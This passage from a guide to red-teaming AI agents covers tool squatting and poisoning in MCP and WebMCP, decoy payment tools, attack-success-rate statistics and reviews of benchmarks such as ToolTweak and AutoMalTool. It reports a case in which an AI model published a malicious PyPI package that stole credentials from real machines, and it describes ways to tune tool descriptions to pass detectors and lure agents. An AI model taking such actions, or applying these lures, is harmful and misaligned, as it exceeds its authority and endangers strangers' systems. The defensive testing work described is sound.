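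In the first, testers set up an agent that poses as a known one and sends commands to another agent. They observe whether the recipient carries out any check and whether it accepts the false identity. A squatter usually waits to be called, so the purchasing exercise tests the client that makes the call. The decoy's server declares the same name as the finance server, and the team records whether the client treats them as one provider. Testers following the guide also forge trust signals, such as an announcement that an agent has earned a high trust score. The equivalent in an exercise on an internal registry would be to put false ratings on the decoy's entry and see whether they sway the person who approves it.

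In the guide's test for substituted dependencies, testers replace a trusted component with a malicious version and see whether the company's scanners detect it. They also check whether the agent verifies the integrity of outside components, using cryptographic checks where applicable. In a squatting test, the team leaves the genuine tool in place and adds a harmless decoy to see which of the two the agent calls. A malware scanner would correctly pass the decoy, so the team looks instead for any check that compares the decoy's provider with the approved one.

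The third part is tracing downstream tools. Testers start a chain of actions, then check the logs for an unbroken path from the agent's first step to the last tool's activity. The guide calls this the most complex capability to test because no generic method covers every kind of tool and action. The furniture maker can narrow the task by following one fake order number from the request to the payment, the receipt and the accounts, first with the approved tool and then with the decoy. An investigator should be able to tell from the company's ordinary logs alone which server received the payment. If the investigator also needs the red team's extra records, the company has a gap in its logging, even if the assistant never chose the decoy.

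Another test in the guide checks whether an agent ignores instructions from one MCP server meant to change how the agent uses another server. This test is closer to tool poisoning, and the team should run it separately, after the trials with the plain decoy.

The guide offers expert advice but no experiments showing how well its steps find weaknesses. Mitigation is also outside its scope, so a team that follows it will still have to work out how to fix the weaknesses the team finds.

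### What automation adds

People can write ten requests and one decoy in an afternoon. Covering fifty tools, or repeating the exercise whenever a model changes, takes software.

Yang and colleagues describe AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source framework from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that divides an agent's weaknesses into four layers and tests each one differently. It uses fixed rules to check the underlying software for known flaws. It uses a language model to audit tools and MCP servers, either by reading their source code or by calling a live server. Another model converses with the running agent and tries to mislead it. The framework tests the agent's own model with large sets of prompts designed to defeat its safety training.

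Squatting falls mainly under the second layer, whose ten patterns for auditing source code include tool-name confusion and tool shadowing. Like other scanners, an audit doesn't show which tool the purchasing assistant would choose. The third layer involves a running agent, but its four families of attack are data leakage, tool abuse, hidden instructions and bypassed authorisation. A team would have to add a test of which rival tool the agent chooses.

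The framework saves money by stopping its search for each type of weakness after one confirmed case. That works when the goal is to find out whether a weakness exists, but the purchasing exercise has to finish all its planned trials to estimate how often the agent calls the decoy.

The scanner for agent skills handles untrusted material in a way worth copying. It never runs the skill it examines, and it can read only the files in that skill's folder. It also treats whatever it reads as data, because a malicious skill could contain instructions aimed at the scanner. A red team that uses a language model to grade its trials needs the same precaution.

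Yang and colleagues tested the skill scanner on 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 marketplace skills. Running on Claude Opus 4.6, the scanner caught 99.7% of the skills it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the others. With GPT 5.5, it caught 99.0% but wrongly flagged 18.7%. The same group built both the scanner and the benchmark. The benchmark covers nine kinds of threat, so these figures don't show how well the scanner would recognise a borrowed name.

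*Automatic Red Teaming LLM-based Agents with Model Context Protocol Tools*, by He, Li and colleagues, presents AutoMalTool, which uses four agents to automate the attacker's side. The first takes a genuine MCP tool, writes a plausible user task for it and rewrites the tool's description to cause a particular error, either a call with wrong inputs or a misreading of the tool's output. The second judges whether a detector would flag the new description. The third runs a simulated agent on the task, once with the original description and once with the altered one, and compares the results. If either check fails, the fourth revises the description, for up to ten rounds.

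He and colleagues applied AutoMalTool to 53 tools for share trading, messaging and file management. On average, it produced an altered tool that passed its own checks in about 85% of attempts, at roughly $0.03 per tool. They then tried a random sample of the altered tools in Claude Desktop, Cline, Cursor and Windsurf, where the intended error occurred in 34.2% of cases on average. Every tool in that sample had already worked on the simulated agent, so success in simulation was a poor guide to results in real applications. The furniture maker can use a simulated assistant to find faults in its test set-up, but it should take its results from a copy of its real assistant.

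He et al. rebuilt the part of AI-Infra-Guard that detects tool poisoning, and it flagged only 23.4% of the altered tools. This result is compatible with scanners' high scores on skills, because the material was different and AutoMalTool had revised its descriptions specifically to pass a detector.

He et al. did not measure squatting. They connected each application to one MCP server at a time to prevent interference between tools, and they left attacks on tool selection outside the study. A red team simulating squatting can reuse their generated tasks and paired comparison, but with two servers connected. It does not need the part that evades detectors, because an inert decoy contains no malicious behavior to conceal. He et al. plan to share their code on request, only with verified researchers and institutions.

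### Planting names in public registries

An exercise inside an isolated copy affects people at a company that agreed to it, but a package in a public registry can reach anyone. In one of Anthropic's three incidents, the fictional company's setup steps for new developers included installing a Python package whose name nobody had registered. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, recognized that whoever claimed the name could run code on the company's machines, so it opened an account on PyPI and published a malicious package under that name.

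The package stayed public for about an hour, until PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time it ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The package sent out the company's credentials, and the model used them to get into more of the company's infrastructure. The model had no information about the company when it published the package.

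With inert code, nobody would have lost any credentials. But the package could still have run on strangers' machines, and the furniture maker's written permission can't cover people who never heard of the exercise. The installation count would also be hard to interpret, because it could include installations by scanners inspecting the package as well as those caused by mistaking one product for another.

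A team should therefore have to show that a private test can't answer its question. The furniture maker can direct its package installer to a private copy of the registry and plant the decoy there, which tests its own staff and agents just as well. The private test won't show how many outsiders would install the lookalike, but a company rarely needs to know that. Researchers who study a whole ecosystem sometimes do.

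If a public test is justified, the team should first check the registry's rules and contact its operator. The package should run nothing on installation and collect no information about the people who install it. Its listing should identify it as a test and give a contact. The label will put off some readers and lower the install count, but hiding the purpose would mean deceiving strangers to get a higher count. The team also needs a removal date and someone to monitor the test throughout. Removing the listing won't remove copies already installed.

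## How are the results measured?

An attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reached a stated goal. A squatter pursues several goals in sequence, so a single exercise can produce several rates. To interpret a rate, readers need to know which goal the team counted and which trials it included in the total.

The furniture maker and its results are invented. The results come from the 200 trials in which the decoy had a similar name (`pay_supplier_invoice`) and a plain description. These trials cover both list positions and both models, as do the 200 trials of the comparison run, so the two sets can be compared fairly. The purchasing assistant called the decoy in 30 trials. The call carried a canary in 24 of them, and it raised an alert in 6.

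### A rate for each stage

The team divides the count at each stage by the number of trials or calls that could have got that far.

| Stage | What the team counts | Divided by | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Trials in which the model received the decoy's name and description | All trials | 200 of 200 (100%) | None needed |
| Selected | Trials in which the model chose the decoy | Trials with the decoy visible | 30 of 200 (15%) | 10.7% to 20.6% |
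| Called | Selections that arrived in the decoy's log | Selections of the decoy | 30 of 30 (100%) | None needed |
| Given a canary | Calls that contained at least one canary | Calls to the decoy | 24 of 30 (80%) | 62.7% to 90.5% |
| Detected | Calls that raised an alert | Calls to the decoy | 6 of 30 (20%) | 9.5% to 37.3% |
| Contained | Detected calls after which someone cut off the decoy before its next call | Detected calls | Not measured | None |

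Whenever the model selected the decoy, the call reached it, because the two payment tools had different names. If the names were identical, the team would also have to count the trials in which the model selected the approved tool but the client sent the call to the decoy.

The results include no figure for containment because a script approved the payments and the alerts only notified staff. Entering 0% would suggest that somebody had tried to stop the decoy and failed. The team has to measure containment in a separate session with staff.

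The 80% figure combines two kinds of leak. Almost any properly completed call includes the fake account number, but sending the fake access key is a sign of oversharing, so the team should count the two separately.

*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) similarly uses stages to study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It follows a canary through four stages (exposed, persisted, relayed and executed) to find where each model's defence takes effect. An overall success rate can't show this, because a low rate could mean that the model resisted the attack or never saw it.

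The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals. Each gives a range of true rates that would fit the result reasonably well. For an observed share p in n trials, the two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 30 calls in 200 trials, this gives 15.66% plus or minus 4.95 points. The interval for alerts is much wider because only 30 calls could have raised one.

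### Different rates from the same trials

In this exercise, the assistant called the decoy in 30 of 200 trials, and leaked data arrived in 24 of those 30. A report could correctly calculate the attack success rate as 15% (calls per trial), 12% (leaks per trial) or 80% (leaks per call).

A fourth report might give the number of leaks that nobody noticed. From the totals alone, that number could be anywhere from 18 to 24. It is 18 if all six alerts came from calls with canaries, and 24 if none did. Finding the exact number requires the trial numbers in the logs, which link each alert to its call.

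Counting requests instead of trials changes the success rate the most. The team ran each of its ten payment requests 20 times in this set. If every trial has a 15% chance of a wrong call, a request has a 96% chance of at least one wrong call in 20 trials. Counting a request as compromised after a single wrong call would therefore probably give a success rate of 90% or 100%.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. One had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%, but the first figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt and the second on a single response. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts, so the two figures don't show which method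 is more effective.

The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The attack success rate was 21.7% when any use of the tool the attacker wanted counted as a success, but 1.2% when the call's arguments also had to show that it did what the attacker wanted. The first rule misclassified 53 of 258 runs because the user's own task often required the same tool. Shaw is an independent researcher who audited one benchmark, so the size of the gap may be unusual, but the same error could easily occur in a squatting exercise. If the decoy and the approved tool are both named `pay_invoice`, a score based on tool names would count every correct payment as a successful attack. The team should instead score by which server ran the call and which canaries that server received.

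A person or a language model has to judge some outcomes, such as whether the assistant told the user that something looked wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for how the judge's errors affect the reported rate. If the judge catches a share T of the real successes and wrongly flags a share F of the failures, the reported rate will average T × p + F × (1 − p), where p is the true rate. A judge that catches 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures would turn a true rate of 15% into about 18%, which is tolerable, but would turn a true rate of 1% into almost 6%. The team should therefore check a sample of the judge's decisions by hand for each model, since a judge can make different mistakes on different models' answers.

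### What the comparison run rules out

In the comparison run, which had no decoy, the assistant paid 190 of the 200 invoices correctly. With the decoy present, it paid 161 correctly, sent 30 to the decoy and got 9 wrong in other ways.

Without the comparison run, the team might have blamed the decoy for all 39 failed payments. That run showed that the assistant gets about 10 in 200 payments wrong even without the decoy, which roughly matches the 9 failures in trials where it didn't call the decoy. There is therefore no sign that the decoy caused further errors in those trials, and the assistant's usual error rate is a poor explanation for the fall from 190 correct payments to 161.

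The run without a decoy also helps to explain leaks. If the assistant puts the fake access key in the approved tool's notes field during that run, it tends to share too much with any payment tool, and removing the decoy would not stop it from doing so.

A comparison run can also expose a faulty measure. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, an agent with no defence to block requests still showed a high rate of wrongly blocked ones, because the scoring had counted missing files and the model's own errors as blocks. The furniture maker can check its scoring in a similar way. Its comparison run has no decoy, so any "decoy call" recorded there must be a scoring error.

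Each of the assistant's 30 calls to the decoy was a breach whatever the reason, but the comparison run doesn't explain why the assistant made them. The decoy's wording may have attracted the assistant, or the assistant may have treated the two payment tools as interchangeable. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave models five tools that could each do the same job. Before any manipulation, a tool received on average about 20% of the requests. Five shares that total about 100% must average about 20%, so this figure hides the models' strong preferences for particular tools. In the comparison run, the decoy received less than the 50% of requests that an even split would have sent it, so the assistant usually preferred the approved tool.

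### From one trial to many sessions

A 15% chance per payment may sound modest, but the assistant makes many payments. If the chance of a wrong call is p in each session and the sessions are independent, the chance of at least one wrong call in n sessions is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each session independently has probability p of a wrong call, the chance that n sessions have none is (1 − p)^n. When p is 15%, the chance of at least one wrong call is 56% after five sessions, 80% after ten and 96% after twenty.

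Sessions are not independent if the agent stores memories or the user clicks "always allow", because one wrong call then makes the next more likely. Each trial began with a cleared memory, so the results describe fresh sessions and may understate how often agents make wrong calls over a month of ordinary use.

The formula can also be wrong when some requests are riskier than others. Suppose three of the ten requests led to the decoy half the time and the other seven never did. The average would still be 15%. An employee who picked one of the ten at random and sent it five times would have a 29% chance of at least one wrong call, not the 56% the formula gives. An employee whose job involved sending one of the three risky requests five times would have a 97% chance. The team should therefore publish a rate for each request alongside the average.

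Differences between requests also affect the Wilson interval, whose formula treats the 200 trials as independent. In this extreme case, the trials would provide little more information about payment requests in general than ten observations would, and a rough interval would run from about 0% to 30%. Evaluators can account for this by recalculating the rate many times from random samples of the requests, keeping each request's trials together. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, warn that some common calculations give invalid estimates of uncertainty. They recommend statistical models that separate the sources of variation and estimate how difficult each test item is.

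### When nothing goes wrong

A run with no wrong calls doesn't prove that the true rate of wrong calls is zero. To find how high the rate could plausibly be, the team can look for the rate p at which a run of n calls would have only a 5% chance of containing no wrong ones. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p close to 3/n.

If an agent makes no wrong calls in 200 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate of wrong calls is about 1.5%. At that rate, a company that pays 1,000 invoices a month could still expect about 15 wrong calls a month. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a wrong call. The bound applies only to the conditions in the test, so it may not hold for a decoy with a different description.

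An attack success rate of zero is also uninformative if the model never saw the attacks. In the benchmark that Shaw examined, the software silently failed to deliver 39 of 43 attacks and still counted each one as a trial. After Shaw fixed the delivery and the scoring, the attack success rate for one model fell from the previously reported 62.8% to 0%. That model had read the planted instructions in 41 of the 43 attacks and followed none of them. By the same calculation, the upper bound on the success rate for those 41 attacks is still about 7%. The first row of the table of stages helps prevent this error, because only trials with a visible decoy belong in the denominator.

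These calculations don't apply to a rule that always gives the same answer. If a client always sends a call to the first server in its list, a hundred trials with the decoy first will produce a hundred wrong calls. The first trial already shows this, and repeating it reveals nothing about a different list order. A Wilson interval of 96% to 100% would imply uncertainty that doesn't exist. The violation rates of 0 and 100 in 100 trials that Anbiaee and colleagues report for such rules are best read as two facts about list order. A second run is worthwhile to confirm that the rule is fixed. After that, the team learns more by changing the order, the names or the client.

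Sneh and colleagues saw a model's choices vary even when its temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, was set to zero.

### How the name of an attack tool changes the score

Even a careful count can be misleading if the test presents the attack unrealistically. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), for example, many attack tools have names that reveal their purpose, such as `DNSPoisoning`. The benchmark has ten scenarios, 400 tasks and more than 400 tools, and the paper reports an average success rate of 84.3% for the most effective attack. Most of the attacks insert an instruction to use a particular attack tool, and the benchmark counts a success when the agent uses it. This is close to squatting, but a squatter usually has to get the agent to choose the tool without such an instruction.

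In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) tested how much the score depends on those names. They took 36 attack tools from the benchmark and gave 32 of them more neutral names, for example changing `DNSPoisoning` to `DNSConfiguration`. The attacker's goal, the tasks and the scoring stayed the same. They ran five tasks per tool, three times each, on two small models, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. In other versions of the test, they changed only the tools' descriptions, or only the spelling and punctuation of the names.

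An attack counted as successful if the agent used the attack tool and didn't refuse at any point. The benchmark's own rule doesn't check for refusals, and between 5% and 28% of the successes under that rule included one.

| Change to the attack tools | GPT-5-mini, change in points (95% interval) | Claude Haiku 4.5, change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | +11.67 (4.44 to 19.07) | +13.21 (6.33 to 21.10) |
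| Neutral descriptions only | 0.00 (−2.96 to 2.96) | −1.16 (−4.60 to 1.94) |
| Spelling and punctuation of names only | −1.67 (−4.44 to 0.74) | −0.74 (−3.46 to 1.66) |

With neutral names, the success rate rose from 36.67% to 48.34% on GPT-5-mini and from 20.85% to 34.06% on Haiku. The intervals for these increases are wide but exclude zero. Karamchandani and colleagues calculated them by resampling whole tools, because runs that share a tool name aren't independent. The increase also appeared under the benchmark's own scoring rule and didn't depend on any single tool. Haiku sometimes failed to produce a usable plan, but the increase stayed between 12 and 14 points however the researchers counted those runs.

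This is good evidence that names affect the score, but Karamchandani and colleagues say they don't know the mechanism. The new names were less threatening, but they also averaged slightly fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. Some also suggested a different function, such as configuring a network service instead of poisoning it. Because the inserted instruction mentions the tool by name, renaming the tool changed the instruction too. The researchers tried to build a tighter comparison with neutral names that matched the originals in form and function. Only 10 of the 32 names passed a blind check of function, so they didn't run the comparison.

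A second benchmark in the same study, MCPTox, tests tool poisoning and gives its tools harmless names such as `fish` and `stone`. Replacing these with explicitly threatening names lowered the success rate on GPT-5-mini by 11.00 points, but harmless names of the same length and format as the threatening ones lowered it by 8.54 points. Most of the effect on that model therefore didn't require threatening words, which casts doubt on the explanation that models avoid such words. On Haiku, the matched harmless names made almost no difference, and the evidence about the threatening ones was inconclusive.

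Agent Security Bench is unrealistic both in its names and in how agents get the attack tool. Its agents choose a few tools for each part of a task, and the benchmark then adds the attack tool to that selection. When Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, let the agent choose freely from a list that still included the attack tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The lower figure is more relevant to squatting, because a squatter can get a tool onto the list but can't make the agent select it.

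### Design choices that follow

A decoy needs a name that a real squatter might choose. One named `fake_payment_tool` would probably attract too few calls and make the assistant look safer than it is. Since a real attacker picks the name, Karamchandani and colleagues recommend reporting the highest success rate across the versions tested as well as the difference between versions. The furniture maker should therefore give separate results for its identical and similar names, because an average would only describe an attacker who picks between them at random.

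Sneh and colleagues found that a tool's position in the list influenced the model's choice. As well as varying the decoy's position, the furniture maker should therefore shuffle the other tools between trials and record each order. Otherwise, the effect of the decoy's position could be mistaken for the effect of its description. The comparison run should use the same set of shuffled orders.

The team can keep the model fixed by requesting a specific dated version, if the provider offers one. For every run, Shaw's software records the model, the software versions, the time and a fingerprint of the test set, which makes later changes easier to trace.

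Some variation will remain in the measurements. Two of the MCPTox versions in Karamchandani and colleagues' study were identical, yet their measured effects on GPT-5-mini differed by about two points. On AgentDojo, the study's third benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 5.36 points fewer of the tasks that needed a particular tool after that tool's name and description were changed, but 5.24 points more of the tasks that didn't need it. The change can't easily explain the gain, and Karamchandani and colleagues suggest that the provider's model may have drifted during the test. They therefore treat the drop as only suggestive. A red team that sees a difference of two or three points between decoys should suspect noise before attributing the difference to the wording.

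Every attack success rate should appear beside the share of tasks the agent completed with and without the attack. Otherwise, an assistant that refuses to pay anyone would get a perfect security score. The furniture maker would report decoy calls in 15% of trials, and correct payments in 95% of trials without the decoy and 80.5% of trials with it.

The exercises also need a meaningful test of task completion. Agent Security Bench checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some models got full marks by calling every available tool. The purchasing assistant counts as completing a task only if the right amount reaches the right account through the finance department's server.

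Some benchmarks combine security and task completion into one score, but they use different completion figures. Agent Security Bench starts from performance without an attack. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) starts from performance under attack, because a rival tool that lures the agent away has no equivalent in ordinary conditions. The first method would start from the furniture maker's 95% and the second from its 80.5%, so the same assistant could get two different scores for the same behaviour.

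## What happens when a lookalike tool is already connected?

Once an agent's client has connected to a squatter's server, the squatter's tool is on the same list as the genuine one. The resolver determines which server gets the call if the two tools have the same name, while the language model selects the tool if the names differ. Researchers have tested both situations in testbeds, and the percentages they report measure quite different things.

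### A payment sent to the wrong server

Anbiaee and colleagues built a small payment system to test the resolver. Its client connects to two MCP servers. One represents a payment company that the bank has approved, and the other represents an attacker. Both servers offer a payment tool with the same name. The attacker has either got a new server onto the client's list or added a tool to a server already on it, but can't break into machines or intercept traffic.

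In every trial, the client receives the same request to authorise a merchant's payment through the official, bank-approved tool. The attacker's server replies to any call with a believable approval and leaves a marker that shows it ran the call. A trial is a violation if the client calls the attacker's tool although the approved one is available. The violation rate is the share of trials that are violations.

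The experiment used three resolver rules. Under "first match", the client picks the first server on its list that offers the tool. Under "best match", it scores each tool's metadata against the request and picks the tool with the higher score. If the scores are equal, it picks at random. Each condition had 100 trials.

| Where the client finds the servers | Resolver rule | Condition | Calls to the wrong provider |
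|---|---|---|---|
| Settings file | First match | Genuine server listed first | 0 of 100 |
| Settings file | First match | Attacker's server listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Registry directory | First match | File names put the genuine server first | 0 of 100 |
| Registry directory | First match | File names put the attacker's server first | 100 of 100 |
| Registry directory | Best match | Genuine tool's metadata contains signs of trustworthiness | 0 of 100 |
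| Registry directory | Best match | Attacker's metadata contains them | 100 of 100 |
| Registry directory | Random choice after a tie | Attacker has copied the genuine metadata | 52 of 100 |

The first six results follow from the rules because each rule always gives the same answer. This includes the best-match score, since the request and metadata stayed fixed within each condition.

Only the last condition involves chance. A random choice between two servers should send about 50 calls in 100 to the wrong one. The observed 52 has a Wilson interval of roughly 42% to 62%, so the result is consistent with an even split. More copies would raise the expected error rate, to about 67% with one genuine tool and two copies.

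No language model appears to have made these choices. The paper calls the client an AI assistant and describes the best-match score as "agent-like", but its account of the experiment names no model. The client selects a provider by list order, a score or a random draw. The violation rate therefore shows how ordinary software handles two identical names, and doesn't measure how well a model would tell the two providers apart.

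The experiment shows that a client can follow MCP and still send a payment to the wrong company, and a single violation would have been enough to show that. The researchers chose the rules themselves and considered them realistic, but they didn't measure how many commercial clients use them, so the results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in real products.

The best-match condition is the most useful for a red team. Its request specified an official, verified tool, but any server's tool description can include those words. A company that tries to make its agent safer by telling it to use "the official tool" may therefore make it more likely to choose whichever tool is described that way. In the purchasing exercise, the furniture maker could add a few such requests and see whether more payments go to the decoy.

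### When the model chooses

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* tests agents that use a language model to choose tools. It contains 65 ordinary tasks, such as finding research papers or planning a trip, along with 304 working tools from 25 MCP servers and 405 attack tools made by altering the genuine ones. It combines tasks, tools and harmful goals into 2,000 attack instances of 12 types. The agent calls real tools, and for most goals the benchmark checks the test environment afterwards to determine whether the attacker succeeded, for instance by looking for a changed phone number in a file.

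Four of the 12 types make a lookalike compete with a genuine tool. In the name-collision type, the lookalike copies the genuine tool's name and description but adds a version suffix to the name. In the three preference-manipulation types, the lookalike puts a general boast about the tool's quality before the genuine description. These tools have ordinary names, so they avoid the threatening labels that distort some other benchmarks.

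The benchmark pairs each lookalike with a second attack and counts a success only if the agent chooses the lookalike and the second attack also works. In some instances, the lookalike returns a false error message with a harmful instruction. In others, it returns text disguised as a new message from the user. The remaining lookalikes request one unnecessary input, the name of the model, and the attack succeeds if the agent supplies it.

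The table gives attack success rates for ten models. The first column of figures shows how often the false error worked when the agent had no genuine tool to choose instead.

| Model | False error, no genuine rival | Similar name and false error | Boast and false error | Boast and false user message | Boast and extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.02% | 15.00% | 11.25% | 23.75% | 11.25% |
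| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.05% | 17.50% | 8.75% | 28.75% | 12.50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.21% | 16.25% | 18.75% | 54.43% | 76.25% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66.55% | 35.00% | 62.50% | 65.00% | 86.25% |
| Qwen3 30B | 25.86% | 6.25% | 41.25% | 36.25% | 41.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.02% | 12.50% | 20.00% | 6.25% | 26.25% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.25% | 13.75% | 55.00% | 37.50% | 55.00% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 65.90% | 15.00% | 35.00% | 18.75% | 25.00% |
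| GPT-4o-mini | 64.92% | 15.00% | 50.00% | 53.75% | 5.00% |
| GPT-5 | 1.31% | 0.00% | 1.25% | 0.00% | 86.25% |
| Average | 39.21% | 14.62% | 30.38% | 32.44% | 42.50% |

These were models of 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

When the names were similar, Claude 4 Sonnet called the lookalike and then obeyed the harmful reply in 15% of instances. It may have called the lookalike in other instances too but ignored the reply. When there was no genuine tool to choose instead, it obeyed a false error 65.9% of the time. If it obeyed at the same rate in both tests, it called the lookalike in about 23% of instances (15 ÷ 65.9). The same calculation gives about 16% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 53% for Qwen3 8B.

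These estimates are rough. For Llama 3.1 70B, the calculation gives 103%, which is impossible, so obedience can't have been the same in both tests for every model. The samples are also small. The name-collision rates differ in steps of 1.25 points, which implies 80 instances per model. At that sample size, a result of 15% has a Wilson interval of about 9% to 24%. Seven of the ten models scored between 12.5% and 17.5%, so the benchmark can't rank them on this attack.

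GPT-5 preferred the boastful lookalike most of the time, despite its score of 0%. The last column shows that it sent its name to the lookalike in 86.25% of instances, which it could only do by calling that tool. The test behind the 0% score could hardly have detected a wrong choice, because GPT-5 was good at ignoring harmful replies and almost never obeyed a false error, even when no genuine tool was available.

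The task completion results support the same conclusion. When the boastful tool replied with a false user message, GPT-5 never carried out the attack, but it called the genuine tool in only 60% of instances. In many of the other 40%, it probably stopped at the boastful tool, which would have been enough for an attacker who wanted only the data in the first call. When the lookalike used a similar name and returned a false error, GPT-5 called the genuine tool in 90% of instances.

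A decoy's inputs can affect the result. GPT-4o-mini called the boastful tool in at least half of the instances with a false error, but the attack with the extra input worked only 5% of the time. When there was no rival tool, the model supplied that input 95% of the time. The extra input may have made the lookalike less attractive than the simpler genuine tool, or the model may have called the lookalike and left the input blank. A decoy meant to test a name should therefore have the same inputs as the genuine tool.

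The fairest way to compare a similar name with a boast is to pair each with the same second attack. When paired with a false error, a similar name had an average success rate of 14.62% and a boast had 30.38%, about twice as high. Some of the difference may come from the suffix in the similar name, since a tool marked as version 1 could look out of date. In the paper's worked examples, the tool with the boast also has a slightly different name from the genuine one, so the boast may not explain the whole gap.

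### What a name does by itself

*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a name. WebMCP is a new protocol that lets a website offer tools directly to an agent, so the agent doesn't have to click through pages. Many sites load scripts from other companies, for example to show advertisements. In the study, an attacker controls one of these scripts and uses it to add or replace tools while the agent is working.

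The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks: searching a knowledge base, preparing a business report, completing a shop checkout and updating a driver. They counted an attack as successful when the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker. In their testbed, every such call sent data to the attacker immediately, so the success rate is in effect the rate at which agents called the malicious tool. It therefore measures the model's choice more directly than the scores in *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* do.

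In one condition, the script added a tool with a neutral name, such as `data_processor`, and a plain description. None of the three models called it. In another condition, the added tool had a plausible business name, such as `report_formatter`. GPT-5.4 called it in 55% of runs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 50% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, an average of 39%. There seem to have been 40 runs per model, so Gemini's lower rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

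Lee and colleagues attribute the 39% to the name alone, but their paper is inconsistent about whether the tool's description was also manipulated in this condition. They write in one passage that it was not, and in another that it warned of problems if the agent skipped the tool. If the warning was present, the 39% reflects the combined effect of the name and the description.

Another comparison in the paper supports the idea that the name has some effect. Agents made substantial numbers of calls to a tool whose name suggested audit logging, but none to a tool with the same neutral description that was named as a diagnostic probe. The paper gives no percentage for the first tool with that description. It seems safe to conclude that a plausible name can attract calls that a neutral one doesn't, but 39% is better treated as an upper limit on the name's share than as a measurement of it.

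These added tools also had no genuine counterpart. The sales-report task needed tools to fetch data, write the report and send it, and nobody had asked for a formatter. The agent inserted an extra step but still completed the task in 83% of runs. The user would have received the report and had little reason to suspect that a copy of the data had gone elsewhere. A red team that checks only whether the agent finished the task would record most of these runs as normal.

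When the script took the genuine tool's exact name before the site could register it, all three models called the malicious tool in every run. WebMCP kept the first registration, so the malicious tool was the only one the models saw under that name. The agent completed the task in only 17% of these runs, because the fake tool usually stopped the work at the first step. Lee and colleagues point out that an attacker could avoid this by returning valid results.

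The study also compares older and newer models. For plausible names, the average rate fell from 52% to 39%, but only because the newer group includes Gemini, which had the lowest rate. Without Gemini, the average didn't change. The older group contains only GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rate fell from 75% for GPT-4o to 55% for GPT-5.4, but rose from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 50% for Claude Opus 4.6.

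The testbed used a software substitute for the browser's built-in WebMCP, and the agent ran outside a normal browser, so the attacks on registration may work differently in a browser with stricter security. The models' responses to tool names depend less on this setup, but four tasks are a narrow sample of what agents do.

### How descriptions shift the choice

A description gives a squatter more room to persuade than a name does. In the WebMCP study, the descriptions of some added tools presented them as a required step in the task. The models called these tools in 59% of runs on average, ranging from 38% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 78% for GPT-5.4. By the definitions used here, this is tool poisoning as well as squatting, because the descriptions contain instructions for the model.

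The attack also worked more often when the script added such a tool earlier. It succeeded in 82% of runs when the tool appeared before any sensitive information had entered the task, 62% when it appeared afterward, and 28% when it appeared just before the final action. A red team that connects its decoy halfway through a task may therefore underestimate the risk from one connected from the start.

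Small changes in the set-up can produce very different results. In one of the study's tests, marking a tool as read-only, which suggests that it can't change anything, was enough to attract calls in 87% of runs. In another, a read-only tool with a different name and description attracted calls in only 6%. The first result appears to rest on about five runs per model in a single task, which is too little evidence to conclude that the read-only mark is especially dangerous. A security team still has good reason to vary the mark in its exercises.

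Sneh and colleagues studied a setting closer to a marketplace, in which the attacker is a legitimate provider who wants more than a fair share of the calls. They took ten tasks, such as finding a weather forecast or checking an email address, with five working tools and 100 requests for each task. In their method, ToolTweak, one language model rewrites a tool's name and description, and a second model handles the requests. The first model then revises the text based on how often the second chose the tool. This repeats for up to ten rounds, and the researchers report the best round.

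The attack raised a tool's average share of the requests from about 20% to 34.0% on Llama 3.1, 45.9% on Qwen 2.5, 48.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, 50.7% on Grok 3 Mini, 73.6% on GPT-OSS and 81.6% on DeepSeek.

Reporting the best round inflates these figures slightly. If a tool's true rate were 20% and rewriting had no effect, the best of ten rounds of 100 requests each would still be about 26% by chance. This bias could account for a good part of the increase on Llama 3.1, but very little of the increase on DeepSeek.

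The researchers also tried a much cruder method, adding the same block of promotional text to every target tool's description. This produced a higher selection rate than ToolTweak on five of the six models, and the rate reached 89.5% on Grok 3 Mini. Part of the text was an instruction to call the tool, so this method also combined squatting with poisoning. An attacker evidently doesn't need a sophisticated method to attract calls, though crude promotion is easier for a person or a scanner to notice.

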